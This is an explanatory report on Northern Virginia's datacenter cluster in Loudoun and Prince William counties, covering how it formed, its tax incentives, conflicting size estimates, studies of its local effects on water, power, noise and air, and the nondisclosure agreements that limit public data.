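# Northern Virginia's Datacenter Cluster and Its Effects on Water, Power, Air and Land

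## Why datacenters concentrated in Loudoun and Prince William

Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of datacenters in the world. A datacenter is a building that houses servers, the computers that store and process data for other computers, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Most of the region's datacenters are in two counties west of Washington, D.C.: Loudoun, which took the lead in the late 1990s, and Prince William, its neighbor to the south. The densest part, around Ashburn in eastern Loudoun, just north of Dulles International Airport, is called "Data Center Alley". The cluster is old enough that utilities, state agencies and university researchers have been able to study its effects on water, electricity supply, air and land.

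Datacenter companies came to Loudoun and Prince William partly because the area had spare power, open land and plentiful water. A single datacenter may therefore do less harm there than in a place without those advantages, but the cluster's total harm may still be greater because so many companies built there.

### What a datacenter contains

The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's nonpartisan research body, published the fullest public study of the industry in the state, *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). A modern datacenter looks like a warehouse from outside. It contains racks of servers, storage drives and network equipment, surrounded by transformers, batteries and cooling machinery. Diesel generators outside the building supply power if the grid fails. Many sites have their own substation, which connects them to a high-voltage transmission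 line.

Datacenter size is usually measured in megawatts (MW) of power, the rate at which a building draws electricity. The power a customer draws is its load. According to JLARC, a small datacenter needs 5 to 20 MW and a large one needs 100 MW or more. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW. Companies increasingly put several datacenters on one site, called a campus, and some campuses now need more than 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW.

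Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. Chips compute by switching billions of transistors on and off, and each switch moves a small electric charge through material whose resistance turns the energy into heat. Power supplies and fans also produce heat, through resistance or friction. A factory can store some of the energy it uses in the goods it makes, but a datacenter sends out only faint pulses of light through its optical fibers. A building that draws 100 MW therefore gives off about 100 MW of heat, day and night, as much as 67,000 household space heaters.

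Operators must move that heat outdoors, or the equipment would fail within minutes. In sites cooled by air, fans or pipes of liquid carry heat away from the servers, a refrigeration machine called a chiller concentrates it, and large outdoor fans blow it into the atmosphere. This uses little or no water but a lot of extra electricity. The other method is to evaporate water. Turning a liter of water into vapor absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that removes all of its heat this way needs about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. For a 100 MW building, that is a little over 900,000 gallons over a full day. Many sites evaporate water only in warm weather, and some never do.

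Two ratios express the trade-off. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computers use, so a PUE of 1.3 means cooling and other overheads add 30% to the computers' energy use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the liters of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Because both are ratios, an operator can improve them every year and still use more power and water as the site grows.

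Datacenters also differ in who owns and uses them. An enterprise datacenter, in JLARC's terms, is one that a company such as a bank or insurer runs for its own records. A colocation company rents space, power and cooling to tenants, often 20 or more in one building, who bring their own machines. Hyperscale datacenters are the largest. They serve the biggest technology companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own some of them and lease others whole.

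### How the cluster formed

The federal government first drew the industry to Northern Virginia. JLARC writes that early data-processing companies settled there in the mid-twentieth century to be near the agencies that hired them. In *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*, published by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, University of Virginia architecture professor Ali Fard says Loudoun was close to the Pentagon and to the headquarters of the CIA, which came to depend on technology contractors.

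Those firms and their networks made the area a natural place for one of the first commercial internet exchanges, where separate networks connect so that data can pass directly between them. In 1992 several network companies joined their lines at an exchange in Tysons Corner, in neighboring Fairfax County, and called it MAE-East. When the National Science Foundation wound down the internet's publicly funded backbone in the mid-1990s, it chose MAE-East as one of a few points where commercial networks would meet. This gave any company that wanted to carry traffic on the East Coast a reason to run cable to Northern Virginia.

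Two of the companies that did so, UUNET and AOL, moved to Loudoun in the late 1990s. UUNET was one of the first firms to sell internet access to businesses, and AOL sold dial-up service to millions of households. AOL laid a dense network of optical fiber around its new campus. The exchange business also moved to Loudoun. MAE-East had become congested, and a single carrier controlled it. Equinix, founded in 1998 to run exchanges that belonged to no carrier, opened one in Ashburn in 1999. Tenants there could rent space for their servers and run a cable directly to any other network in the building, and Ashburn gradually replaced Tysons Corner as the place where networks connected.

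After the dot-com crash of 2000 and 2001, Loudoun had far more of this infrastructure than anyone was using. It also had large, flat parcels of business land near the airport, where aircraft noise made the land unattractive for housing. Electricity from Dominion Energy, the region's main utility, was cheap. In a 2016 profile for *Site Selection* magazine, Rasmussen put Loudoun datacenters' electricity rates at 28% below the national average. The county's economic development office sponsored that profile, but JLARC also lists reliable, cheap energy among the causes.

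The county government then began recruiting datacenters. Buddy Rizer became Loudoun's economic development director in 2007, shortly before the housing market collapsed. By his figures, 81% of the local economy depended on residential real estate. "We lost a third of our tax base almost overnight," he told NOTUS. He flew around the country to pitch the county to Amazon, Microsoft, Equinix and the datacenter landlord Digital Realty. He offered them empty buildings, AOL's unused fiber, land and power, largely left over from the crash. The county also had one of Virginia's largest systems for reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater that industrial users take in place of drinking water. Datacenters could use it to cool their servers.

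Loudoun offered developers fast approval, cutting the process to six months. It also allowed datacenters by right on much of its business land, so a project that met the zoning rules needed no public hearing or county board vote. Ross Litkenhous, a developer who now builds elsewhere, told *Virginia Business* magazine that this policy sped up growth and also produced "patchwork" development, with power lines crossing farms and backyards (Janney 2026, *Beyond Loudoun*). The county ended by-right approval in March 2025.

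County officials were eager to attract datacenters because they bring in a lot of tax revenue and need few public services. A county can tax the building and the expensive servers inside it, which companies replace every few years. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical datacenter of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, so it adds few children to the schools and few cars to the roads. Datacenters provide 38% of Loudoun County's General Fund revenue and occupy less than 3% of its land, according to *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, a slide presentation (Rizer, 2025).

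### What the state tax exemption added

In 2010, according to JLARC, Virginia exempted large datacenters and their tenants from sales tax on servers, network gear, cooling machinery and generators. NOTUS dates the legislature's decision to 2008, and both dates could be right if the law took effect later. A company originally had to invest at least $75 million and create 100 jobs to qualify; the thresholds are now $150 million and 50 jobs.

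Lawmakers expected to forgo about $1.5 million in tax revenue through the exemption. It saved companies $928 million in fiscal 2023, JLARC found, and $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to state figures that Janney cites. NOTUS puts the 2025 saving at $1.9 billion and calls the exemption Virginia's largest tax break. About 90% of the industry uses it, and under current law it expires in 2035. Legislators tried and failed to end it sooner in 2026, but they passed a new tax on the electricity datacenters consume.

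SDI Alliance's *Loudon Tax Incentives* includes JLARC's 2019 conclusion that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to Virginia otherwise. That share is large but plausible for a business that spends most of its money on taxable machines, replaces them every few years, and can choose among many states with similar exemptions (NOTUS counts 37). However, company representatives have an interest in saying that the exemption matters, and JLARC's 2024 study relies partly on what they reported about how they choose sites.

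The exemption also cannot explain why datacenters concentrated in one part of Virginia, because it applies across the state. JLARC found 80% of the industry in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax. Most likely, the exemption kept companies from taking new projects to other states, while fiber, power and Loudoun's recruiting determined where in Virginia they built.

Datacenters came later to Prince William. According to NOTUS, builders completed only 10 there between 1986 and 2016, then six in 2017 alone, four of them for Amazon. One early Amazon campus, in Haymarket, was part of a $600 million contract to provide cloud computing to the CIA, so federal demand was still drawing datacenters to the region some twenty years after the first exchange. In 2016 the county created a Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District, which steers datacenters to areas that already have power lines. As land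 in Loudoun grew scarce and expensive, Prince William offered the same fiber and the same utility nearby. JLARC called it the fastest-growing locality in the state in 2024.

### Why customers pay to be near other datacenters

Much of the datacenter industry crowded into a few square miles despite cheaper land and power elsewhere, partly because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between buildings. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. A message and its reply take about a tenth of a millisecond between two buildings 10 kilometers apart, and 20 milliseconds or more between Virginia and Texas. This delay hardly matters to a person reading email, but it matters a great deal to a company that keeps two live copies of a database in separate buildings, because the software must wait for both copies to record each change before it moves on. Cloud companies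 therefore place the datacenters of one region close together, but far enough apart that one fire or flood will not stop them all.

The other reason is that tenants can connect to one another directly. A bank that rents space in the same building as its cloud provider and internet carriers can run a cable to each of them instead of paying for a long-distance line. Each new tenant therefore makes the location more attractive to the next. JLARC adds that the cluster has built up a local supply of contractors, tradespeople and property specialists with datacenter experience.

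Rents are consistent with this account. In mid-2025, space in Northern Virginia cost $190 to $235 per kilowatt, against $160 to $180 in Atlanta, the next largest market, according to figures from the real estate firm CBRE in GlobeSt's *US data center capacity reaches record levels but more still needed* (2025). Tenants paid roughly a fifth to a third more in Northern Virginia, and only 0.7% of the space there was vacant. Part of that premium reflects a shortage of power connections, though, and the figures do not separate this from the value of being near other datacenters.

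In *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, Ma (2026) used records for 3,005 counties from 2010 to 2024 to test whether counties with more datacenter floor area also gain more new generating capacity. Ma used double machine learning, in which one algorithm predicts each county's new capacity from its income, population density, economic output, location and year, and another predicts its datacenter floor area from the same facts. The method then tests whether counties with more datacenter floor area than predicted also gained more generating capacity than predicted.

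A 2.7-fold increase in a county's datacenter floor area was associated with a modest increase of about 3 MW in new capacity there. The estimate fell to about 2 MW when Ma limited the influence of extreme cases such as Loudoun, and it stayed near 2 MW when Ma compared new capacity with the previous year's datacenters. The estimate was nearly 5 MW in the West, negative in the Northeast, and indistinguishable from zero in the South, the census region that includes Virginia.

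Ma studied where power plants appear once datacenters exist, so the results don't explain why datacenters cluster. They do bear on one rival explanation, that companies simply settle beside power plants. Ma found no unusual growth in generating capacity in the years before a county's first datacenter, and read the comparison with the previous year's datacenters as evidence against that explanation, but conceded that companies may choose sites in anticipation of new plants. The effect Ma found, 3 MW of local generation, would also supply very little of the 100 MW that one large datacenter can draw, so the rest must come over transmission lines from elsewhere. That fits Loudoun, which attracted its datacenters with a strong grid connection and did not need plants of its own.

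Ma's estimates are uncertain. The year-by-year results have very wide margins of error, and the jump in new capacity that Ma emphasizes, three years after a county's first datacenter, could be zero. Ma also reports an effect of 508 in a placebo test that randomly reassigns datacenter dates, and it is unclear how that number relates to the 3 MW in the main result. The study's review of earlier research on siting is more useful here. In that research, power is the most important factor, and fiber and proximity to an internet exchange are almost as important, especially for work that cannot tolerate delay. These findings support the usual account of Ashburn, but nobody has yet reliably measured how much datacenters benefit from being near one another.

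### How large the cluster is

Prince William publishes better figures than Loudoun because its assessors need them to set tax bills. The county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) lists 55 completed buildings. Of these, 39 are ready-to-run "turnkey" datacenters, with 9.8 million square feet and 1,483 MW of capacity in total. The other 16 are "powered shells", which developers build and tenants then equip. They total 2.5 million square feet and an estimated 442 MW. Another 17 buildings, with 4.5 million square feet, were under construction.

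Loudoun County has approximately 250 datacenters, with 51 million square feet in Data Center Alley, according to *Data Center Boom* (Murph, 2026), a feature in the D.C. Bar's magazine. The latest power figures are from 2024, when JLARC used electric utilities' peak-load forecasts to estimate that Virginia's datacenters use about 5,050 MW. It put about half of that in Loudoun, which implies roughly 2,500 MW for the county.

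| | Loudoun | Prince William |
|---|---|---|
| Completed datacenters | about 250, autumn 2026 (Murph) | 55 buildings, tax year 2025 (Prince William County) |
| Floor area | about 51 million sq ft | 12.4 million sq ft |
| Power | about 2,500 MW of load, 2024 (half of the state total from JLARC) | about 1,925 MW of capacity, partly estimated |

The two power figures in the table measure different things. Load is the power utilities expected customers to draw at the busiest hour, while Prince William's figure is the power its buildings could support. The county gets that figure from owners where it can, and otherwise from building plans, state permits or a count of the backup generators. For powered shells, it assumes 175 watts per square foot. JLARC's totals work out to about 80 watts of load per square foot across the state, compared with about 150 watts of capacity per square foot in Prince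 William's turnkey buildings. Part of the difference is room for growth, since tenants fill a new building over several years.

Counts of buildings differ even more. For the end of 2025, Janney gives 200 datacenters operating in Loudoun and 117 in the pipeline. In the same article, the property data firm CoStar counts 254 in the whole state, 58% of them (about 147) in Loudoun. CoStar's count is lower because it focuses on large industrial buildings and leaves out small telecom sites. A study for the county found 162 with building permits in 2023, according to *Data Centers in Loudoun*, a page by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a regional conservation group. The page adds that the number of approved buildings remains unclear.

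Datacenter counts differ partly because some count sites and others count buildings. JLARC found about 150 sites in Virginia but 340 buildings, and Prince William's online map of projects has separate layers for the two. The dates of the counts are also unclear. Janney gives Prince William 44 datacenters at the end of 2025, the same number that Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) gives for January 1, 2024. The county's later figure of 55 is also ambiguous, because one passage of the tax report dates the inventory to the start of 2025 and another to the end.

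Estimates of floor area also conflict. Rizer's September 2025 slides give 43 million square feet "(+6m)" for Loudoun, where the extra 6 million is presumably space under construction. Washington Examiner's *Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative* gives 49 million without making that distinction. JLARC's half share of 63 million would be less than 32 million. Nine months of building can't explain the gap between Rizer's figure and JLARC's, so they must rest on different records or definitions.

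The market figures that investors use depend on where each firm draws the region's boundaries and whose datacenters it counts. The real estate firm CBRE counted 3,480 MW in Northern Virginia in mid-2025, while its rival JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) shows 5,574 MW of colocation space at the same date, 60% more. Both firms focus on space for lease. CBRE typically leaves out owner-occupied datacenters, as Hansen (2026) explains in *Georgia has no peers for data center construction*, so its count omits much of what Amazon, Google and Microsoft have built for themselves.

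Megawatts are the best measure for comparing places, provided the figures come from a single source and use the same date and boundary. A count of buildings gives a 2,400-square-foot site, the smallest JLARC found, the same weight as a million-square-foot hall. Megawatts track electricity use and heat directly, and they give at least an upper limit for water use if the cooling system is known. For environmental questions, actual load is better than capacity, because capacity includes equipment that isn't switched on. Floor area is the right measure for questions about land.

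### The claim that 70% of internet traffic passes through

Many articles and speeches about Ashburn repeat that 70% of the world's internet traffic flows through it. An early version of the claim appears in Rasmussen's 2016 profile, which states that "up to 70 percent" passes through Loudoun's datacenters each day. The profile gives no method or source for the figure, and its sponsor was the office responsible for attracting datacenter companies to the county.

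The figure is hard to believe. In 2016, by the same profile, Loudoun had 9 million square feet of datacenters operating or under development. Even in 2024, when the cluster was several times larger, JLARC put Northern Virginia at 13% of the world's datacenter capacity and 25% of capacity in the Americas, using data from the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield. Capacity doesn't measure traffic, since a site with many network connections can pass along far more data than it stores. But most internet traffic is video, and companies such as Netflix and Google keep copies of popular videos inside local networks around the world so that they don't have to cross an ocean. A film watched in Seoul or São Paulo normally doesn't pass through Virginia, and there is no reason for traffic within China to go there either.

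The claim may be left over from the 1990s, when a large part of the internet's much smaller traffic crossed MAE-East. The words "up to" also make it easy to meet, because a peak on one network at one moment would be enough. Ashburn is one of the most important interconnection points in the world, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact claim.

### Whether the area still leads

Northern Virginia is by far the largest datacenter market in North America by installed capacity. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) lists 4,496 MW there in mid-2026, up 29% in a year, compared with 1,803 MW in Atlanta. Northern Virginia had 41% of the capacity in the eight largest North American markets that CBRE tracks, and only 0.2% of its space was vacant. Tenants took more new space there in the first half of the year than in any other market.

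Northern Virginia also leads in hyperscale datacenters, though by a narrower margin. The market research firm Synergy Research Group, in *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), put Northern Virginia and greater Beijing together at 17% of world capacity. TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers* puts Northern Virginia alone at nearly 12%.

New construction has been shifting to other markets. Atlanta had nearly 2,900 MW under construction in mid-2026, more than Northern Virginia for the first time in CBRE's records. Synergy found that hyperscale capacity in Texas had grown 71% in a year, against 36% worldwide, and its chief analyst said that Northern Virginia no longer figured as highly in new plans as it once had. JLL expects Texas to pass Virginia as the largest market by 2030, according to Building Design+Construction's *Unprecedented data center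 growth extends beyond traditional markets*, although this compares a state with several clusters to a state with one dominant cluster.

Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 comparison ranks markets by the conditions they offer developers, so a market can fall in the ranking because it is full. It put Dallas first, Atlanta second and Virginia third, according to *World Data Center Rankings 2026* (Durban, 2026).

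Within Virginia, datacenter growth is spreading south. According to CoStar, Loudoun has 58% of the state's operating datacenters, 51% of those under construction and 16% of those proposed. Land where datacenters are allowed is scarce, power connections are slow, and many residents now object to new buildings. In November 2026 the county's supervisors voted to delay approvals of datacenters and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*).

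### How much of the load is AI

Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the two counties' datacenter activity is AI. JLARC names AI as a significant driver of new demand, alongside e-commerce, streaming and business software, but does not estimate its share. Ma could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing and lists this among the study's limits. The same companies run both, often on one campus, and utility meters record only the total. Measurements of water, air or noise in the two counties therefore apply to datacenters in general, unless a researcher has identified what the machines were doing.

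According to NOTUS, Loudoun has had the world's largest concentration of datacenters since 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. JLARC found that Virginia's datacenter space had more than doubled since 2020, with over a quarter of it built in 2022 and 2023. A datacenter takes 12 to 18 months to build, so companies must have started most of the space in JLARC's count before the surge of spending on AI that followed ChatGPT. They built it for cloud services, storage and networking, but they can later refit a building with AI chips without changing how it looks from the outside.

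Northern Virginia's AI work is probably weighted toward running finished models for customers rather than training new ones, though this is inferred from the economics and no one has measured it. Training a large model takes weeks, and nobody is waiting for a reply at each step, so it can be done wherever power is plentiful. Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* (2026) documents that shift, with Texas and the Midwest holding 33% of US hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 but accounting for 53% of planned additions. Location matters more when customers are waiting for a model's replies, particularly if the model has to work with data they already keep in Ashburn.

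Prince William's figures show no jump in the power density of new buildings, though AI servers use much more power per rack. The county's turnkey datacenters averaged about 148 watts of capacity per square foot in tax year 2024 and 151 a year later, while the newly built space averaged about 110. This is weak evidence against AI-driven growth, because the county infers some of its megawatts from floor area and companies equip new halls in stages. Another 184 MW of the year's increase came from adding power to buildings that were already running.

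## Two broad studies of local effects and the measures they used

Most research on Northern Virginia's datacenters deals with one effect at a time, such as water use or noise. Two groups have tried to cover them all. JLARC's 2024 review is a long official study of the whole state. *The Cloud Next Door* (Ngata, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) reports early results from a much smaller project on Northern Virginia alone. Neither group took many measurements, so their conclusions depend heavily on other people's records and on interviews.

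### How JLARC studied the industry

In December 2023 the state legislators on JLARC directed its permanent staff to study datacenters. Their resolution cited the industry's demand for energy, residents' concerns about noise and appearance, and the sales tax exemption. They set ten tasks, including a growth forecast and an assessment of the effects on natural resources, electricity rates and nearby residents. The resolution also required state agencies and local governments to provide data on request, which gave JLARC records that outside researchers usually can't get.

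JLARC's staff conducted more than 250 interviews with 165 stakeholders, including nearly 40 with 12 datacenter companies and developers and nearly 20 with residents and neighborhood groups. The staff also toured two operating datacenters and visited eight neighborhoods near existing or planned ones. Interviews were the main evidence on some questions. For example, JLARC reported no evidence so far that datacenters lower the value of nearby homes, but its staff had asked neighborhood groups, county assessors and real estate agents and had not analyzed sale prices.

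For physical effects, JLARC used existing records and placed no water meters, air monitors or sound meters of its own. To list the state's datacenters, its staff began with the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) air permits that operators need for their diesel generators, and matched them to county property records. Six water utilities supplied figures for 2023, mostly for individual unnamed buildings. DEQ supplied generator emissions for 2015 to 2023. The noise readings came from local officials who had responded to complaints, so they don't represent typical sites. They also include traffic and all other sound at the location.

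Outside consultants modeled the power system. Researchers at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center used utilities' past sales to forecast electricity demand in three cases: datacenters grow without constraint, demand grows half as much, or no new datacenters are built. The consulting firm Energy + Environmental Economics (E3) used each forecast to calculate peak demand for each year, then estimated which power plants and transmission lines would meet it and what they would cost. E3 also worked out how much of that cost Dominion's residential customers would pay under existing rules.

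JLARC acknowledged limits in the consultants' methods. Past sales can't fully reflect how companies will use AI. E3 also left out the cost of many future transmission lines inside Dominion's own area because they are hard to predict, so JLARC's estimate of the effect on household bills may be too low.

### A preliminary study of Northern Virginia

Ngata and colleagues, from MIT and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, presented their six-page paper at a computing conference in July 2025 as "late-breaking work", a category for research still in progress. They planned to combine measurements with interviews and give both equal importance. Both are needed to find out, for example, how loud a building is and why a retiree feels misled about what the county would build next door.

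The researchers interviewed people including residents, conservation professionals, engineers who had worked at utilities such as Dominion, and planners under contract to cloud companies. They don't say how many interviews they did. Most early participants came from environmental organizations and local communities, so the sample probably leans toward people who worry about datacenters. The researchers sorted attitudes into concerned, incentivized and indifferent, but they had not yet done their planned systematic analysis of the transcripts.

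They also proposed measures for five categories of local effect. The table lists these measures alongside the reported results and the closest evidence in JLARC's review.

| Category | Proposed measure and unit | Proposed data source | Results from Ngata and colleagues | Closest evidence from JLARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource strain | WUE (L/kWh), land covered (acres), distance to homes (meters) | Company sustainability reports, utility records, zoning maps | None, proposed only | Total water use of most buildings, land area, distance to residential zones |
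| Power grid strain | Outages per year, average length (minutes) | Grid and utility outage records | None yet, analysis under way | Modeled demand and the power plants it would require |
| Economic effects | Change in electricity and water bills (dollars per month) | Utility billing data, federal price data | None of their own, cited JLARC | Modeled future electricity bills |
| Noise | Sound level at several distances (decibels) | Field measurements, including with a phone app | Two readings in Ashburn | Local officials' readings after complaints |
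| Air pollution | Concentration of nitrogen oxides and fine particles (µg/m³) | Federal air monitors, NASA satellites | None, proposed only | Tons emitted, from state records |

The two Ashburn sound readings are the only physical measurements the researchers took themselves. They cited a Bloomberg analysis of sensors in homes, which suggested that electricity was more distorted near datacenters.

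Even when both groups addressed the same effect, their measures often aren't interchangeable. JLARC had the gallons of water a building used but not its computing energy, so its figures can't be used to calculate WUE. It had the tons of pollution that generators emitted, while Ngata and colleagues wanted the concentration in the air people breathe. Converting emissions to concentrations requires a model of wind, distance and the hours the generators ran.

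Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its evidence supports. The researchers write in the introduction that datacenters' benefits "certainly do not outweigh negative local impacts", but they never total the benefits or the harms. Such a comparison would be difficult in Loudoun County, which depends heavily on datacenter taxes. They also cite JLARC for the claim that datacenter growth will raise monthly household electricity bills by $37 by 2040, but JLARC estimated an increase of $14 to $37.

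### Four questions to ask of any measure

To interpret a figure about a datacenter's local effects, a reader needs to know whether it is a total or a ratio, whether it is an average or a peak, what area it covers, and what it compares the datacenter with.

A datacenter with a low water usage effectiveness (WUE) can still use enough water to cause problems locally. In the dry Brazilian state of Ceará, a company is building a 300 MW datacenter at Pecém that will pump groundwater for cooling, as dos Santos Filho reports in *Data Centers* (2026). The company expects to use less than 30 cubic meters a day, but a technical report by federal prosecutors puts the figure at 88, or about 23,000 gallons. Even at the higher figure, the WUE would be about 0.012 liters per kilowatt-hour at full load, a quarter of the maximum for companies that want Brazil's datacenter tax break. Prosecutors and public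 defenders sued in September 2026 to stop the site from opening before further studies, arguing that most people nearby depend on wells. They are concerned about whether the aquifer can supply everyone, which WUE doesn't measure.

Water utilities must build pipes and treatment plants for the days of highest use, and power companies must plan for the hour of highest load. Averages can hide these peaks. JLARC found that most datacenter buildings use no more water in a year than a large office building, but an annual total can't show how much they use in July. Of the six utilities that gave JLARC data, two supplied only annual figures, three supplied monthly figures, and one supplied daily figures.

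The area measured matters most for noise and air pollution, which weaken with distance. JLARC found that datacenter generators produce a small share of Northern Virginia's air pollution. They could still cause high concentrations on the nearest street, however, and JLARC noted that the state's monitors don't effectively capture such local effects. Similarly, a loud reading at a datacenter's fence is weak evidence of noise in a neighborhood a mile away.

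The comparison is the hardest part, because it requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same place without the datacenters. Nobody can observe that, so researchers use substitutes, and each has a weakness:

- **The same place before the datacenters.** Other things change too. Northern Virginia's air became cleaner as the industry grew, according to JLARC, because emissions from cars and other sources fell by more than generator emissions rose. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that datacenters had improved the air.
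- **A similar place without datacenters.** Ngata and colleagues compared a neighborhood 200 feet from a datacenter with one two miles away. The two may differ in other respects, such as traffic or aircraft noise from Dulles.
- **A model.** The forecast with no new datacenters leaves all the existing ones in place. The gap between it and the other forecasts therefore represents future growth, and it can't show what the present cluster has already done to demand or bills.

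Effects on land are also hard to judge, because the site would rarely have stayed an empty field without the datacenter. JLARC noted that Loudoun and Prince William are among Virginia's fastest-growing counties, so builders would probably have used some of the datacenter land for housing, shops or distribution centers. A datacenter is a large loss of open land compared with a farm, but compared with a warehouse it probably brings less truck traffic and needs far more electricity and more generators. Neither group estimated what builders would otherwise have put on each site.

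Electricity is similarly complicated because Virginia belongs to a regional grid run by PJM, which covers several eastern and midwestern states. If a company abandoned a site in Loudoun and built in Ohio instead, the land use, noise and generators would move, but the same grid would still have to supply the power.

### Two sites with the same ratios

PUE and WUE give little information about local effects, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two datacenters each have computers that draw a steady 100 MW, a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 0.3. Each site then draws 120 MW in total and uses about 69 million gallons of water a year.

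The operators of Site A and Site B would report identical efficiency, but their local effects would differ. Site A is in an industrial district, half a mile from the nearest house. It evaporates about 190,000 gallons of reclaimed water a day all year and connects to a substation with spare capacity. Site B is 200 feet from a subdivision and buys drinking water from a small-town utility. It evaporates about 760,000 gallons a day, but only in the three hottest months. If the utility can deliver 4 million gallons on a hot day, Site B takes 19% of that when residents are watering their lawns. Site B also needs a new transmission line across several farms.

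Sultana and Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond PUE*, propose an audit meant to tell such sites apart. Every quarter, an auditor would score each site from 0 to 100 in five categories: water (25% of the total), energy efficiency (20%), carbon and renewable power (20%), local disclosure and impact (20%), and compliance with regulations (15%). Water would count for more where it is scarce. An unresolved major violation would cap the total at about 40, so good scores in other categories couldn't make up for it.

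The audit would also grade the quality of the data. Level 0 means no public information, level 1 is a developer's own projection, and level 2 is a cap on use with penalties for exceeding it. At level 3 a utility meters the site but doesn't publish the totals, and at level 4 an independent auditor has direct access to the readings. The projections for one campus in Yorkville, Illinois, show why level 1 ranks low. Developers first expected it to use 500,000 gallons of water a day, but by July 2026 the projection was 42,500, with a switch to air cooling. JLARC's water data, which came from utilities and covered mostly unnamed buildings, would come closest to level 3.

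Nobody has yet tried the full audit. Sultana and Ahmed examined three Illinois sites and could not produce a verified total for any of them from public records. They count only the water and energy used on site, which leaves out the water that power plants consume, and they acknowledge that the weights need testing. Noise has no category of its own, a serious omission for the people living next to Site B, and would affect the score mainly through residents' complaints.

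### Whether Virginia's results apply elsewhere

In the same November 2026 paper, dos Santos Filho objects to using evidence from one country to predict the effects of datacenters in another, and cites the work of Ngata and colleagues as an example. Brazil got 86.8% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2025, so a datacenter there causes lower average emissions than an identical one on a grid that relies more on fossil fuels. An industry survey estimated that about 80% of Brazil's datacenter stock uses closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its liquid. Forecasts of household bills depend on how American utilities recover their costs. He adds that two sound readings without a documented procedure are not enough evidence of noise pollution, even in Ashburn.

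He applies the same standard to reassuring claims. A closed loop inside a building can still pass its heat to a tower outside that evaporates water. Companies' statements about Pecém did not settle the dispute over its wells.

The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to people who might misuse the Virginia study, and dos Santos Filho names nobody who has done so. Ngata and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their first analysis covers only Northern Virginia's very large datacenters, and they plan to study other places and types of site. They hope others will copy their method, which is a much weaker claim than saying others will find the same effects.

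An engineer who knows a datacenter's load and cooling system can estimate its water use wherever it is, but the effect of that use on the surrounding area depends on the local water supply.

JLARC describes Virginia as relatively rich in water, but some localities lack major rivers and have limited groundwater. Only two utilities in the state, one of them Loudoun Water, have permission to supply reclaimed water for evaporative cooling. A rural county without a large river or a reclaimed-water system can't assume that its experience will match Loudoun's.

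### Nondisclosure agreements and missing data

Ngata and colleagues say a key challenge is the lack of accurate, detailed data on datacenters' water use and electrical loads, and they expect to rely partly on estimates. The data are lacking partly because local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, in which they promise to keep a company's information confidential.

Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent public-records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed datacenter. They found that 25 of 31 had at least one non-disclosure agreement, according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Bonds had begun looking into these agreements around Fredericksburg, south of Prince William, after learning that developers used them in Prince William. The Fredericksburg-area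 agreements often keep a project's size and its energy and water needs confidential, and sometimes the company's name, according to Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*.

Virginia's public-records law reinforces these promises. It exempts certain proprietary information that a company gives a public body in confidence during economic development talks. Orange County's staff initially relied on this exemption to withhold two of the agreements themselves, SWVA Today reported. Stafford and Spotsylvania counties blacked out the water amounts in their service agreements for datacenter cooling and called the amounts trade secrets, according to FXBG Advance's *How Much Water Have Local Governments Promised to Data Center Companies?*. A water authority in southwestern Virginia did the same with contracts for a planned Google site, according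 to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026).

Companies and officials say nondisclosure agreements protect business secrets and let them negotiate freely. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), the chief executive of Applied Digital, a datacenter developer, says that because his company's shares trade publicly, an unannounced project is inside information, and an agreement keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. But West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana attracted a $10 billion datacenter without any such agreement and posted the water, power and land documents online. The insider-trading argument also no longer applies once a company announces its project, while secrecy about water can last for years.

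The secrecy limits even researchers with legal powers. JLARC obtained water figures for most buildings, but mostly without names, so it is hard to connect a building's water use to its cooling system or its neighbors. JLARC also found that developers can be reluctant to share water estimates with local governments, that officials disagreed about whether they could demand them, and that some localities approved projects without exchanging this information with their water utility. It recommended that the legislature explicitly allow localities to require the estimates.

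In 2026 the legislature instead required utilities, starting January 1, 2027, to report how much water they sell to datacenters as a group, with drinking water separate from other water, according to WHRO's *New regulations beef up data centers' required water use reporting in Virginia* (2026). The reports will be monthly where possible and quarterly otherwise. The Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2026) also requires the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, to compile an annual report on datacenters' contracted electricity demand, water use and generators, with the first due on October 1, 2026.

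Monthly totals will help show how much datacenters add to summer demand for water, which annual figures can't show. They won't show which site is responsible, because figures for individual datacenters remain trade secrets. A utility with only one datacenter customer may be an exception, because its datacenter total would be that customer's use.

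## Water use from Loudoun Water and the Potomac River

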